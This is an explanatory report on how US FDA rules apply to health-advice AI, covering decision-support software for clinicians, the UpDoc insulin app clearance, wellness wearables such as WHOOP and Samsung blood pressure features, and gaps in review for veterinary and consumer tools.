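# Gaps in the regulation of health-advice AI outside human medicine

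## Three kinds of health-advice software and the controls on them

Health-advice software takes in information about a body, such as an X-ray, a pulse reading or a typed list of symptoms, and returns an assessment or a recommendation. It is used for hospital patients, healthy people with smartwatches, and animals such as dogs. Much of it now runs on artificial intelligence (AI), meaning models that learned from large collections of examples to read images or write answers. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which legally include some health-advice software. The makers of that software may have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective before selling it, a step called premarket review. Other health-advice software reaches users without this review.

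The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The trade publication MedTech Dive reported 331 authorisations in 2025, more than in any earlier year. As of June 2026, none of the authorised devices appeared to use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images and powers chatbots.

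### The products

Clinical decision support (CDS) software gives information or recommendations on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) cites a 2014 federal report that counted automatic reminders, documentation templates and diagnostic tools as CDS. One program might suggest an antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and recent hospital stays, while another might measure a suspicious nodule on a CT scan. When hospitals buy such software, a doctor or nurse reads the output and can reject it.

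Wellness apps and wearables go directly to the public. A general wellness product is low-risk and meant to support a healthy lifestyle rather than address a disease, such as a step counter, a sleep tracker or a meal-planning app. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), the category can also include a watch that estimates blood pressure through a skin sensor, if the maker meets a list of conditions. Users usually interpret the readings on their own.

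Veterinary tools do for animals what both of these do for people. A veterinary device is a medical device, including software, that its maker intends only for use in animals. Clinics also use equipment made for people, so the FDA's *Animal Medical Devices* passes on recall notices for human ventilators, infusion pumps and glucose sensors. Who uses a veterinary tool matters a good deal, because a vet who runs a dog's X-ray through an image reader can also examine the dog, listen to its chest and decide that the software is wrong. An owner who photographs a rash and asks an app whether to drive to the clinic can't examine the animal or judge the app's answer as a vet can. The owner is using consumer-facing advisory AI, which gives health advice to a layperson, about themselves or an animal, with no professional in between.

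General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude cut across all these groups. People already ask them about their own health and their pets', and the same chatbot can take a doctor's question about a drug dose, a runner's about sleep and an owner's about a limping cat. The models behind chatbots are also used in more specialised products. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that many generative AI devices are built on a general-purpose model from another company, which may disclose more or less about how the model works. Such devices accept open-ended questions and can answer similar questions differently. Testers cannot list in advance every question a user might type, so these devices are harder to test than a nodule detector, which has a single task and makes mistakes that can be counted.

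### Intended use

Congress gave the FDA authority over devices, not over software in general. According to the FDA, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an article intended to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease in people or other animals, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Whether software is a device therefore depends largely on its intended use, the purpose for which the seller offers it.

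The eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, the relevant federal regulation, bases a product's purpose on "objective intent", which is what an outsider could conclude from the evidence, regardless of what the seller privately had in mind. That evidence includes advertising, spoken statements by sales staff, the product's design and the circumstances in which it is distributed. A "not medical advice" disclaimer is also evidence, but it does not settle the purpose by itself. Even a use that the seller never advertised can count if the seller knows about it. However, if a company's device is already lawfully on the market, the FDA will not infer a new intended use solely because the company knows that health care providers use the device in that way.

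Intended use can also change after a product leaves its maker. If a distributor buys a product meant for one purpose and offers it for another, the distributor must supply labelling that fits the new purpose. Two products with identical code can therefore have different intended uses, and one may be a device while the other is not.

In 2016 Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device through the 21st Century Cures Act. The act excluded software for running a health care facility, keeping patient records, storing or displaying certain data, and encouraging a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease. It also excluded some clinical decision support software for professionals.

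### Premarket review

For products that remain devices, the amount of scrutiny depends on risk. The FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* sorts devices into three classes.

| Class | Risk | Usual way to market |
|---|---|---|
| I | Lowest, with minimal potential for harm | Most need no premarket submission |
| II | Moderate | 510(k) for most; De Novo for a new type of device |
| III | Highest: supports life, sits inside the body, or could pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury | Premarket approval (PMA) |

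An elastic bandage needs no submission. The Congressional Research Service found that most AI-enabled devices have been class II and that most came to market through the 510(k) route.

In a 510(k), the company has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already lawfully on sale, the "predicate", in intended use, technology and, where needed, test performance. The maker of a new nodule detector, for example, would show that it does the same job about as well as an older one. The company may not sell the product until the FDA sends a letter agreeing. According to the FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation*, the predicate can be a device from before 28 May 1976 or one that the agency has since found equivalent to an earlier device, so a chain of comparisons can go back many years.

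A weak predicate could let in weak successors. In *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, the FDA responds that it examines safety and performance data in every case, that the average submission has more than doubled in length since 2009 to over 1,000 pages, and that it has barred 1,758 devices from serving as predicates, 84% of them since 2012. It adds that fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices a year are recalled in either of the two more serious grades. The recall rate is weaker evidence of safety for software than for hardware, because a recall starts with somebody noticing a fault, and a pump that stops is easier to notice than a report that leaves out a small tumour.

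The De Novo route is for new devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate. A company can apply directly, or after the FDA has rejected its 510(k) because the device had no suitable predicate. It must show that "general controls", the basic requirements for all devices, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, either alone or with "special controls" written for that type of device. It must also show that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. The FDA aims to decide in 150 days, not counting time waiting for the company's answers. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, a successful application creates a new legal category, and the device can then serve as the predicate for later 510(k)s. One De Novo decision may therefore set the requirements for many competing devices. If the FDA declines the request, the device stays in class III and the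 company may not sell it.

Premarket approval (PMA), the route for class III devices, is the strictest. The company has to prove with clinical data that its device is safe and effective, and cannot rely on a comparison with another device.

How these controls should apply to generative AI is unsettled. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that suggested a "competency assessment", loosely modelled on how physicians are trained and examined. The company would first run the software through benchmark tests and then confirm its performance in clinical use. The agency took comments until 19 October. Patients, providers and companies sent in hundreds, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026), and the policy was still to come in November.

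### Registration, listing and incident reports

Once a device may lawfully go on sale, its manufacturer registers its premises with the FDA, confirms the details every year and lists the devices it sells. This gives the agency a record of who makes what. The FDA states that neither registration nor listing means it has cleared or approved a device, so the words "FDA registered" on a box do not show that the product works.

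Manufacturers must also follow rules on quality management and labelling. They may not sell a device that is adulterated (defective or contaminated) or misbranded (falsely or inadequately labelled). These prohibitions apply to every class of device, including devices that don't go through premarket review.

Incident reporting rules require manufacturers to tell the FDA about certain malfunctions and about any death or serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to. This reporting is the main part of postmarket surveillance, which collects evidence of failure and harm once a product is in use. It works only if somebody connects the injury to the device. The connection is obvious when a heating pad burns someone, but if an app advised a patient to rest and the patient came to hospital two days late, the admitting doctor may never hear about the app.

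The FDA can also announce that it does not intend to enforce some or all of these duties for a product that is still legally a device, which is called enforcement discretion. The FDA's *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications* applies this policy to many programs that pose minimal risk, such as those that help patients manage a disease without suggesting specific treatments. Their makers do not have to submit an application, register with the agency or list their products, so the FDA's databases do not show how many of these products exist.

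The Cures Act excludes some software from the definition of a device, so the FDA cannot regulate that software as one. When the FDA instead exercises enforcement discretion, it keeps the power to regulate and could use it at any time. It sets out much of this policy in guidance documents, which bind neither the agency nor companies and can change quickly. For example, the FDA issued new CDS guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. The FDA requires no premarket review, registration or incident reports from companies that make devices only for animals.

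### Licences, consumer law and lawsuits

The remaining controls lie mostly outside the FDA. State boards license doctors, nurses and vets, and can suspend or revoke the licences of those who practise badly. Licensing holds the individual responsible, so a radiologist who signs a mistaken report is responsible for it even if someone else's software suggested the mistake. The FDA generally does not regulate how vets use lawfully marketed devices in their practice. Licensing law also usually requires a vet to know the animal (the "veterinarian-client-patient relationship") before diagnosing or prescribing. When an app advises an owner directly, there may be no vet involved and so no licence to suspend or revoke.

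Consumer-protection law deals with what sellers promise. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against a company that deceives its customers, for instance by advertising an accuracy figure that no tests support. It is harder for them to act against a company that promises very little, even if its product gives poor advice. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) handles dangerous consumer goods, but its authority generally does not extend to medical devices. For some wellness gadgets, regulators first have to work out which agency is responsible, and the FDA keeps the option of consulting the CPSC about that.

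Lawsuits come last, after somebody has suffered a loss. The person suing generally has to show that a company or professional breached a legal duty and that the breach caused the harm. Causation is hard to prove with advice, because a person read it and then chose what to do. Who should be responsible is already in dispute before the FDA. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers want the agency to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them.

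### Two models, four products

Suppose one company owns two AI models. The first marks suspicious areas on chest X-rays. The company sells it to hospitals, where a radiologist sees the marks alongside the patient's X-ray. It also sells the same model to veterinary clinics for use on dogs' chest X-rays, and many of those clinics have no radiologist on site.

The second kind is a language model that the company sells as a wellness coach and also offers as a general chatbot. The coach asks about sleep, meals and exercise and suggests an earlier bedtime. A parent might tell the chatbot that a three-year-old has vomited four times since supper, and a pet owner might type almost the same thing about a dog.

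| Product | Model | Whose body | Who acts on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital X-ray reader | Image | A human patient's | A radiologist |
| Dog X-ray reader | Image | A dog's | A vet |
| Wellness coach | Language | The user's own | The user |
| Chatbot | Language | A child's or a dog's | A parent or an owner |

Each of the four products can do harm by being wrong. The image model may miss fluid around the lungs in a person or a dog. The chatbot may advise waiting until morning when a child is badly dehydrated or a dog has swallowed a sock that is blocking its gut. Advising less urgent care than a case needs is called under-triage. The wellness coach can make the same error if a user mentions chest pain in a conversation about jogging. To find out how often such errors happen, the company would have to validate each model separately for each use, by testing it on cases it was not built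 from. Good results on human images don't show how well a model reads a dog's chest, which has a different shape and different diseases. The four products are subject to different rules, although they use only two models.

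## How decision software for doctors is reviewed before sale

When Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in 2016, it dealt with clinical decision support in one provision, section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software falls outside the definition if it meets all four of the provision's criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or sensors.
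2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a treatment guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

The company that makes the software usually judges for itself whether the software meets the criteria, which the Congressional Research Service says can be difficult. If the company decides the software does, it can start selling it without telling the FDA.

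### The four criteria

The rule on images and signals applies to the hospital X-ray reader, however carefully a radiologist checks its marks. The FDA interprets "medical image" broadly to include CT scans, pathology slides, photographs of skin, and even pictures taken for other purposes if the software analyses them for a medical one. Signals include the electrical trace of a heartbeat, and a pattern is a series of repeated measurements. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is therefore ordinary medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two and gives examples instead of a cut-off. For instance, five successive intervals between heartbeats from a portable monitor form a pattern, but a lung patient's average number of steps per day does not.

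A written report about an image counts as medical information, but the image itself does not. Software can read a radiologist's report of low bone density and list follow-up options without counting as a device, but it does count as one if it analyses the scan. The information must also come from well-understood and accepted sources, such as clinical guidelines, peer-reviewed studies and approved drug labels.

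To avoid being classed as a device, software must give its recommendations to a professional, not to patients or caregivers, and must leave the decision open. A ranked list of arthritis treatments meets these requirements, as does a warning that two drugs interact. A sepsis alarm does not, because it gives a specific diagnosis and calls for immediate action.

To let doctors review a recommendation independently, the FDA recommends that the company explain in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, and how it was developed and tested. The output should also point out missing or unexpected patient data. In one FDA example that fails this review test, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and its label states its purpose, intended users and patients. The program still counts as a device because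 the doctor cannot tell what information it uses, whether the test cases were independent of the training cases, or which variables drove the recommendation.

Software for urgent decisions also fails the independent-review criterion, since the doctor is unlikely to have time to review its advice. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions. A doctor may follow wrong advice, or miss something because no prompt appeared. Urgency makes this worse, but a doctor with a full waiting room can also accept a non-urgent suggestion without checking it. The criterion requires only that the software make checking possible, not that doctors actually check.

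### What changed in 2026

The FDA published its first final guidance on these criteria in 2022. Under that version, a program that gave one specific answer, including a risk score for a particular disease, counted as a device. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee argued that the FDA had added conditions with no basis in the statute and was holding back new tools. The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026, the same day it revised its wellness guidance. The National Law Review reported that the FDA did not seek public comment on either.

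The most important change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA still considers a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction to fail the third criterion. But the agency now intends to exercise enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program may name one antibiotic after considering a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. It may offer one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable, or recommend either a surgeon or conservative treatment for a patient with chronic back pain. A professional has to review the result in each case.

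A sensible reason for this is that the 2022 policy encouraged developers to add second-best options to a list just to keep their software outside the device definition, which does not help doctors or patients. The drawback is that the developer now decides when only one option is appropriate, for patients it has never seen, and no FDA reviewer checks that decision before sale.

The other changes are smaller. In 2022 the FDA defined medical information largely by what clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients. That test is no longer decisive if accepted sources support the information's relevance to care. The FDA also stopped treating urgency as a separate reason for failing the third criterion, although software for urgent decisions still fails the fourth. The reissue of 29 January only deleted a leftover reference to time-critical decisions.

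Lawyers and consultants disagree about how much the updates changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls them incremental, and Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes clarification, more examples and "some pragmatic relaxation". JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* describes a significant shift, counting both guidances and the FDA's withdrawal on 7 January of a separate document on the clinical evaluation of medical software. (The 29 January version still lists the withdrawn document among the FDA's existing policies.) Both views are reasonable because the effect depends on the product. Very little changed for software that reads scans, but a company selling a risk calculator based on ordinary patient records may no longer need a review.

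### The cardiovascular example

The FDA illustrates the new policy with a program that predicts a patient's risk of cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks. The program uses weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for brain natriuretic peptide, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. Its output is a specific prediction, so it does not meet the third criterion. The FDA nevertheless extends its discretion to the program, so the company can sell it without review.

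Suppose the company changes only the period, so that the program predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The inputs are the same, and much of the code could be too. But a doctor who sees a high score must now act at once and cannot first check how the program reached it. The program therefore also fails the independent-review criterion, so the discretion no longer applies and the FDA continues to oversee the software.

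The company could instead keep the long-term prediction and add data on genetic variants whose relevance to the recommendation is not established. This version also stays under FDA oversight. The agency does not say which criterion the software fails, but its general definitions suggest that it fails two. The FDA treats datasets of genetic variants as patterns, which software outside the device definition may not analyse. Accepted sources also do not support the use of unproven variants. A doctor knows roughly what high blood pressure means for a patient's heart but has no comparable way to weigh an unproven variant.

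The FDA's position is less clear for predictions between 24 hours and the distant future. The agency extends its discretion to a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but not to one that predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements to guide immediate care. Software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings such as heart rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure is also a device, and the FDA gives no time period in that example. The developer of a 30-day heart failure score would have to work out from these examples how the FDA would treat its product, or ask the agency.

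A long-term risk score can also do serious harm. If it underestimates a patient's risk, the patient may go without preventive drugs for years. Under enforcement discretion, the company would not have to report a heart attack even if someone later linked it to the score.

### What a reviewed product has to show

UpDoc, an insulin app for adults with type 2 diabetes, took the usual route to market, 510(k) clearance. The company applied on 29 September 2025 and received clearance on 23 December (K253281). A doctor prescribes the app and enters a treatment plan with the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by typing, chatting or speaking. The software works out the next dose from the doctor's plan.

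The company had to show that UpDoc was substantially equivalent to an older insulin calculator, the d-Nav System. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the two have the same intended use, kinds of user and settings. The main differences are that UpDoc accepts speech and chat and records symptoms. If a patient reports a symptom that the doctor's plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

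The company submitted its software specifications, a risk analysis, test results and cybersecurity information. It also had patients and clinicians try the product to show that they could carry out the critical tasks safely. The FDA required the documentation it expects for software of "major" concern, because a wrong insulin dose can seriously injure someone. But the summary lists only "Not applicable" under clinical studies. The review established that the software worked as designed, that people could operate it and that it resembled a product already on sale, but not that patients who use UpDoc control their diabetes better than patients who don't.

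Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, traces UpDoc to a randomised Stanford trial of a voice-based AI for managing insulin in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). UpDoc did not need to repeat such a trial for its new product. According to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 510(k) does not require prospective testing on people, and many AI devices enter the market with little or no clinical evaluation.

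In its clearance letter, the FDA (2025) reminded the company of the usual duties after sale, such as registration and incident reporting. The company also needs a new 510(k) before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or any major change in intended use. Selling a changed device without one counts as adulteration and misbranding.

This creates a problem for software that developers want to update often. Congress responded in 2022 by authorising predetermined change control plans, in which a company describes future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. UpDoc's plan lets the company add languages, insulin products and ways of entering data, and raise the maximum dose that a doctor can set. The dosing logic has to stay deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same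 dose. About a tenth of the AI devices cleared in 2025 came with such a plan, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Makers of devices that can connect to the internet also have to plan how they will find and fix security flaws after sale, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

### The count, and the question of language models

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, the latest of them authorised on 29 June, IntuitionLabs found. Mesko, in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, breaks down the same total by route:

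| Route to market | AI-enabled devices |
|---|---|
| 510(k) | 1,553 |
| De Novo | 40 |
| PMA | 21 |

Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the devices, or about 76%. The total is incomplete. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* explains that the agency finds devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their public summaries and classifications. The agency can therefore miss a device whose maker does not use those terms.

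Sources disagree over whether any authorised device uses a large language model, the kind of AI that powers chatbots. Mesko wrote in September 2026 that none did. However, McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reported that on 25 June UpDoc's maker had announced clearance of what it described as the first medical software with patient-facing language models. HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) linked the announcement to the December 2025 clearance. Innolitics was less sure and thought the company might have meant a newer clearance that was not yet public.

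The FDA's records for K253281 do not confirm the company's claim, since neither the decision summary nor the clearance letter and its attachments mention a language model. They describe a "Conversation Service", also called UpDoc Agent, that patients can talk or write to. A language model may well handle the conversation, since Innolitics cites press reports from 2024 that UpDoc's technology used several, including OpenAI's GPT-4. But the FDA records state that the dosing instructions come solely from the treatment protocol the doctor has defined, so the FDA did not clear a chatbot that sets insulin doses on its own.

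If a language model does handle the conversation, it could still cause a wrong dose by recording the wrong facts. A patient might say their glucose is 118, which is close to normal, and the app might record 180, which is high. Over several days, errors like this could lead the doctor's rules to raise a dose that should have stayed the same. The public documents give no error rate for the conversation. The company may have supplied one privately, because the FDA says its public summaries leave out most of what an application may contain. The FDA has said it will explore ways to tag devices that contain language models. It encourages companies to disclose these models in their summaries but does not require them to do so for the list.

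### Clinical evidence and recalls

The FDA's review is the benchmark for judging products that avoid it, but reviewed products often have little clinical evidence behind them. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial register and the medical literature for every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients from the start of the study. Twelve had posted results, and three had been studied for their effect on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

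Companies may still have tested the other devices. A search like this can miss a trial that does not name the product, and companies often test image software on stored scans without registering a trial. Such tests can show how often a program finds tumours that radiologists have already confirmed, but not whether doctors who use it treat patients better or whether those patients live longer. Lunde attributes the shortage of stronger studies partly to the 510(k) route's reliance on older devices, and partly to weak financial incentives and the difficulty of running trials at several hospitals.

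IntuitionLabs describes an earlier review of 691 AI devices, which found that 1.6% cited data from a randomised trial and 5.8% were eventually recalled, mostly for software faults. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* reports that few AI devices had been formally withdrawn from the market, but that missing information about clinical performance studies was among the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall. This association suggests that clinical testing is more than a formality, though it does not prove that better studies would have prevented the recalls, because a company that does little clinical testing may also be careless in writing and maintaining its software.

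Some faults may never lead to a recall, because hospitals may not measure how an AI device performs after they install it. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has asked the FDA to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee devices in use. On 3 December 2026 ECRI (2026), a health care safety non-profit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in practice. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reported that ECRI had already begun looking for hospitals to help develop a way of evaluating the devices. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker urged buyers to decide how they would detect a failure and who would have the authority to switch the device off.

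## How wellness apps and wearables avoid review

The exclusion for clinical decision support requires the user to be a health care professional, so a company that sells directly to the public cannot rely on it. If the company offers its product for wellness, it can instead avoid premarket review through an exclusion in the 21st Century Cures Act or through an FDA policy.

### The statute and the policy

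The exclusion in section 520(o)(1)(B) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers only software, which must be intended "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and be "unrelated to the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, prevention, or treatment" of any disease or condition. A program that plays music to help people relax meets both requirements, as does one that records workouts, so neither is a device.

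The FDA's general wellness policy covers physical products, such as a wristband with a sensor, as well as software. It includes some products whose makers mention a disease. The FDA does not examine whether a low-risk wellness product is a medical device, and if it is one, the agency does not enforce the rules on premarket review, registration, labelling, manufacturing quality or incident reports. The FDA cautions that coverage by the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

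A company may mention a chronic disease if experts generally accept that a healthy lifestyle helps with it. It may then claim only that the product "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it. For example, a company can offer an app that tracks sleep, work and exercise to help users live well with anxiety. The policy no longer applies if the company claims that the app treats an anxiety disorder.

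The policy excludes products that pierce the skin, sit inside the body or use a technology, such as a laser, that could hurt someone without specific controls. These are mostly physical dangers. The FDA acknowledges that an exercise tracker may be inaccurate, but does not treat this as a safety risk if the company makes no claims about disease. That is reasonable for a step count, but harder to defend for a blood pressure reading, which people may use to decide whether to see a doctor.

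### Blood pressure, oxygen and glucose

The 2019 version of the policy left it unclear which body measurements could count as wellness. According to Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), the FDA accepted some blood oxygen products but required 510(k) clearance for blood pressure monitors, and for continuous glucose monitors even when companies sold them for wellness. The version of 6 January 2026 allows products to estimate all three solely for wellness uses, under six conditions:

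1. The product does not pierce the skin or sit inside the body.
2. It involves no intervention or technology that may endanger people without specific regulatory controls.
3. Its maker does not intend it for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating a disease or condition.
4. Its maker does not intend it as a substitute for a device that the FDA has authorised.
5. Its claims, functions and outputs do not prompt or guide specific clinical action or medical management.
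6. It does not show values that mimic clinical ones, unless testing or published research has validated them.

The FDA accepts the manufacturer's own testing as validation. It sets no maximum error or minimum number of test subjects and does not require the manufacturer to submit its results, so in practice the manufacturer decides whether they are good enough.

In one of the FDA's examples, a wrist-worn product that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure qualifies as a wellness product if its blood pressure values are validated. A glucose sensor with tiny needles does not qualify, even if its maker warns people with diabetes not to use it. A watch that estimated glucose with light alone could qualify in principle, but the FDA said in a separate safety notice that it had not authorised any smartwatch or smart ring to measure glucose on its own.

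### The WHOOP dispute

The blood pressure rule followed a public argument with WHOOP, a company that sells a screenless fitness band by subscription. By May 2025 its top membership included Blood Pressure Insights. Users enter three readings from an ordinary blood pressure cuff. The band then shines light into the skin to track blood flow during sleep, and each morning the app estimates systolic pressure (when the heart beats) and diastolic pressure (between beats). WHOOP says it trained the model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members.

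FDA officials met WHOOP twice that May and sent it a warning letter on 14 July. In the letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), the agency argued that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, and that the feature was therefore a medical device. It pointed to a green, yellow and orange gauge that indicated a target range, and to WHOOP's statement that higher blood pressure may be a sign of poor sleep. Disclaimers did not change the agency's view, partly because some people were already using the feature to monitor their high blood pressure. Since WHOOP had no clearance for the feature, the FDA considered it adulterated and misbranded.

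The agency also argued that the feature was not low-risk. If a person with hypertension gets falsely low readings at home and a high one at the doctor's office, the doctor may attribute the high reading to "white coat hypertension", a rise in blood pressure caused by the visit. The patient may then go untreated, and hypertension can lead to a stroke or heart attack without causing symptoms first.

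WHOOP replied in *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature* that the feature was a wellness tool and that the Cures Act excluded it from the definition of a device. It added that the app carried clear disclaimers and that members should have access to data about their own bodies. In August it refused to disable the feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). On 16 September, the FDA told the public in *Do Not Use Unauthorized Devices for Measuring Blood Pressure* (2025) to avoid every unauthorised wearable that claimed to measure blood pressure.

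Karow (2026), in *WHOOP, There It Is*, observes that by the FDA's reasoning a bathroom scale would be a medical device, because weight is associated with obesity. But she also criticises WHOOP for advertising "medical-grade" insights and for selling the blood pressure feature in the same tier as its FDA-cleared heart features. FDA Law Blog's *HHS Divided* (2025) contrasted the FDA's warnings with the position of its own department, whose secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., wanted every American to use a wearable within four years.

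The January 2026 guidance largely gave WHOOP what it wanted. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) wrote in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that it "guts" the warning letter, because measuring blood pressure no longer automatically makes a product a medical device. The FDA offered no new evidence that wrong readings were less dangerous than it had argued six months earlier. It even kept its advice that companies consider whether the agency actively regulates products of the same type, which was one of its reasons for finding that WHOOP's feature was not low-risk.

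The FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026. A spokesperson told MedTech Dive that WHOOP had changed the feature, including the boundaries on its dial, so that users would not think it was classifying their blood pressure clinically. In *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), the FDA states that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against the feature "as modified". It does not accept WHOOP's argument that the statute excludes the feature. WHOOP therefore relies on enforcement discretion, which the FDA can withdraw.

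### What a user with a dangerous reading would be told

Samsung began offering blood pressure readings on its Galaxy Watches in the United States on 31 March 2026. It told Android Authority (2026) that the feature needed no FDA clearance because it was not for medical use and followed the January guidance.

Under that guidance, a product may tell users that "evaluation by a healthcare professional may be helpful" when a reading is outside the range appropriate for wellness. The notification may not name a disease, call the reading abnormal, mention a clinical threshold or recommend treatment. The product also may not provide ongoing alerts intended to manage a disease.

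Suppose a 60-year-old woman wakes with a headache and her watch displays a blood pressure of 178/115 mmHg. American doctors generally diagnose hypertension from 130/80, and a reading above 180/120 with symptoms such as chest pain is an emergency. Under the guidance, the watch could notify her that her reading is outside the wellness range and that a professional's opinion may be helpful, but not that the reading is dangerously high or that she should see a doctor today. A user only slightly outside the range might get the same message. The guidance permits these notifications but does not require them, so another company's watch might display only the number.

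Samsung's US instructions advise people to see a medical professional if they are concerned about their health, but do not explain which readings should concern them. A more helpful UK support page from Samsung (2022) tells people with a high reading to rest, measure at least twice more, and contact a doctor or the emergency services immediately if the readings are still "abnormal". In the United States, the feature could lose its wellness status if the app gave the same advice, because the advice calls the readings abnormal and recommends a specific action.

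People with the highest blood pressure may get no reading. Samsung lists its watch's upper limits as 180/120 for measurement and 170/110 for calibration. Someone whose cuff shows a systolic pressure of 185 cannot calibrate the watch within those limits, although the cuff reading should already have alerted them.

The rules on clinical values are also hard to reconcile. A product may show values that mimic clinical ones if they are validated, but it may not show diagnostic thresholds or claim clinical accuracy. This may mean that the watch can display a reading of 178 but not the diagnostic threshold of 130 needed to interpret it. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that each company then seems to need its own "wellness" range, separate from the clinical one, and that similar products might use different ranges. Covington adds that a company with well-validated readings will struggle to tell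 customers so without making a forbidden claim.

References to disease cause a similar problem. The FDA's guidance allows a company to claim that exercise may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure, but it also disqualifies products whose advertising refers to specific diseases. In its launch announcement, Samsung (2026) notes that 119.9 million American adults have high blood pressure, then states that the feature is not intended to prevent or diagnose it. The guidance could support treating that announcement as either acceptable or disqualifying.

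### How accurate the readings are

Madeira, Esteves and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Safety of Smartwatch Blood Pressure and Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, tested the Galaxy Watch 6 on 50 Portuguese adults aged 50 to 89. They calibrated the watch for each person, then took three simultaneous readings with the watch and a cuff monitor. Average systolic pressure was 134.9 mmHg on the watch and 135.6 on the cuff. The two devices' systolic readings were within 5 mmHg in 76% of cases and more than 15 apart in 2%.

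Individual readings were less reliable at high pressures. Of the 150 systolic readings, the cuff recorded six between 170 and 180, while the watch recorded only one. Both instruments recorded eight readings of 160 or more, so the watch did not miss high blood pressure altogether.

The test conditions favoured the watch, because participants sat at rest shortly after calibration and the researchers used the same cuff monitor to calibrate the watch and to check it. Ordinary users go up to 28 days between calibrations. Madeira and colleagues also cite a study of an older Samsung watch whose readings were biased towards the calibration value, which made low pressures look too high and high pressures too low. If newer watches share this fault, a user whose blood pressure rises after calibration will see only part of the rise.

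The watch's blood oxygen readings agreed only moderately with those of a fingertip sensor. The readings differed more at lower oxygen levels, where errors matter most.

Other cuffless devices show a similar pattern. *Continual Versus Occasional Blood Pressure (COOL-BP) in Remote Hypertension Management* compared a wrist monitor with home cuffs in 25 patients. Systolic pressure averaged 4.9 mmHg higher on the wrist, and the differences had a standard deviation of 11.3 mmHg. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between 17 mmHg below the cuff and 27 mmHg above it. Some of that spread reflects real changes in blood pressure, because patients took the two kinds of reading at different times.

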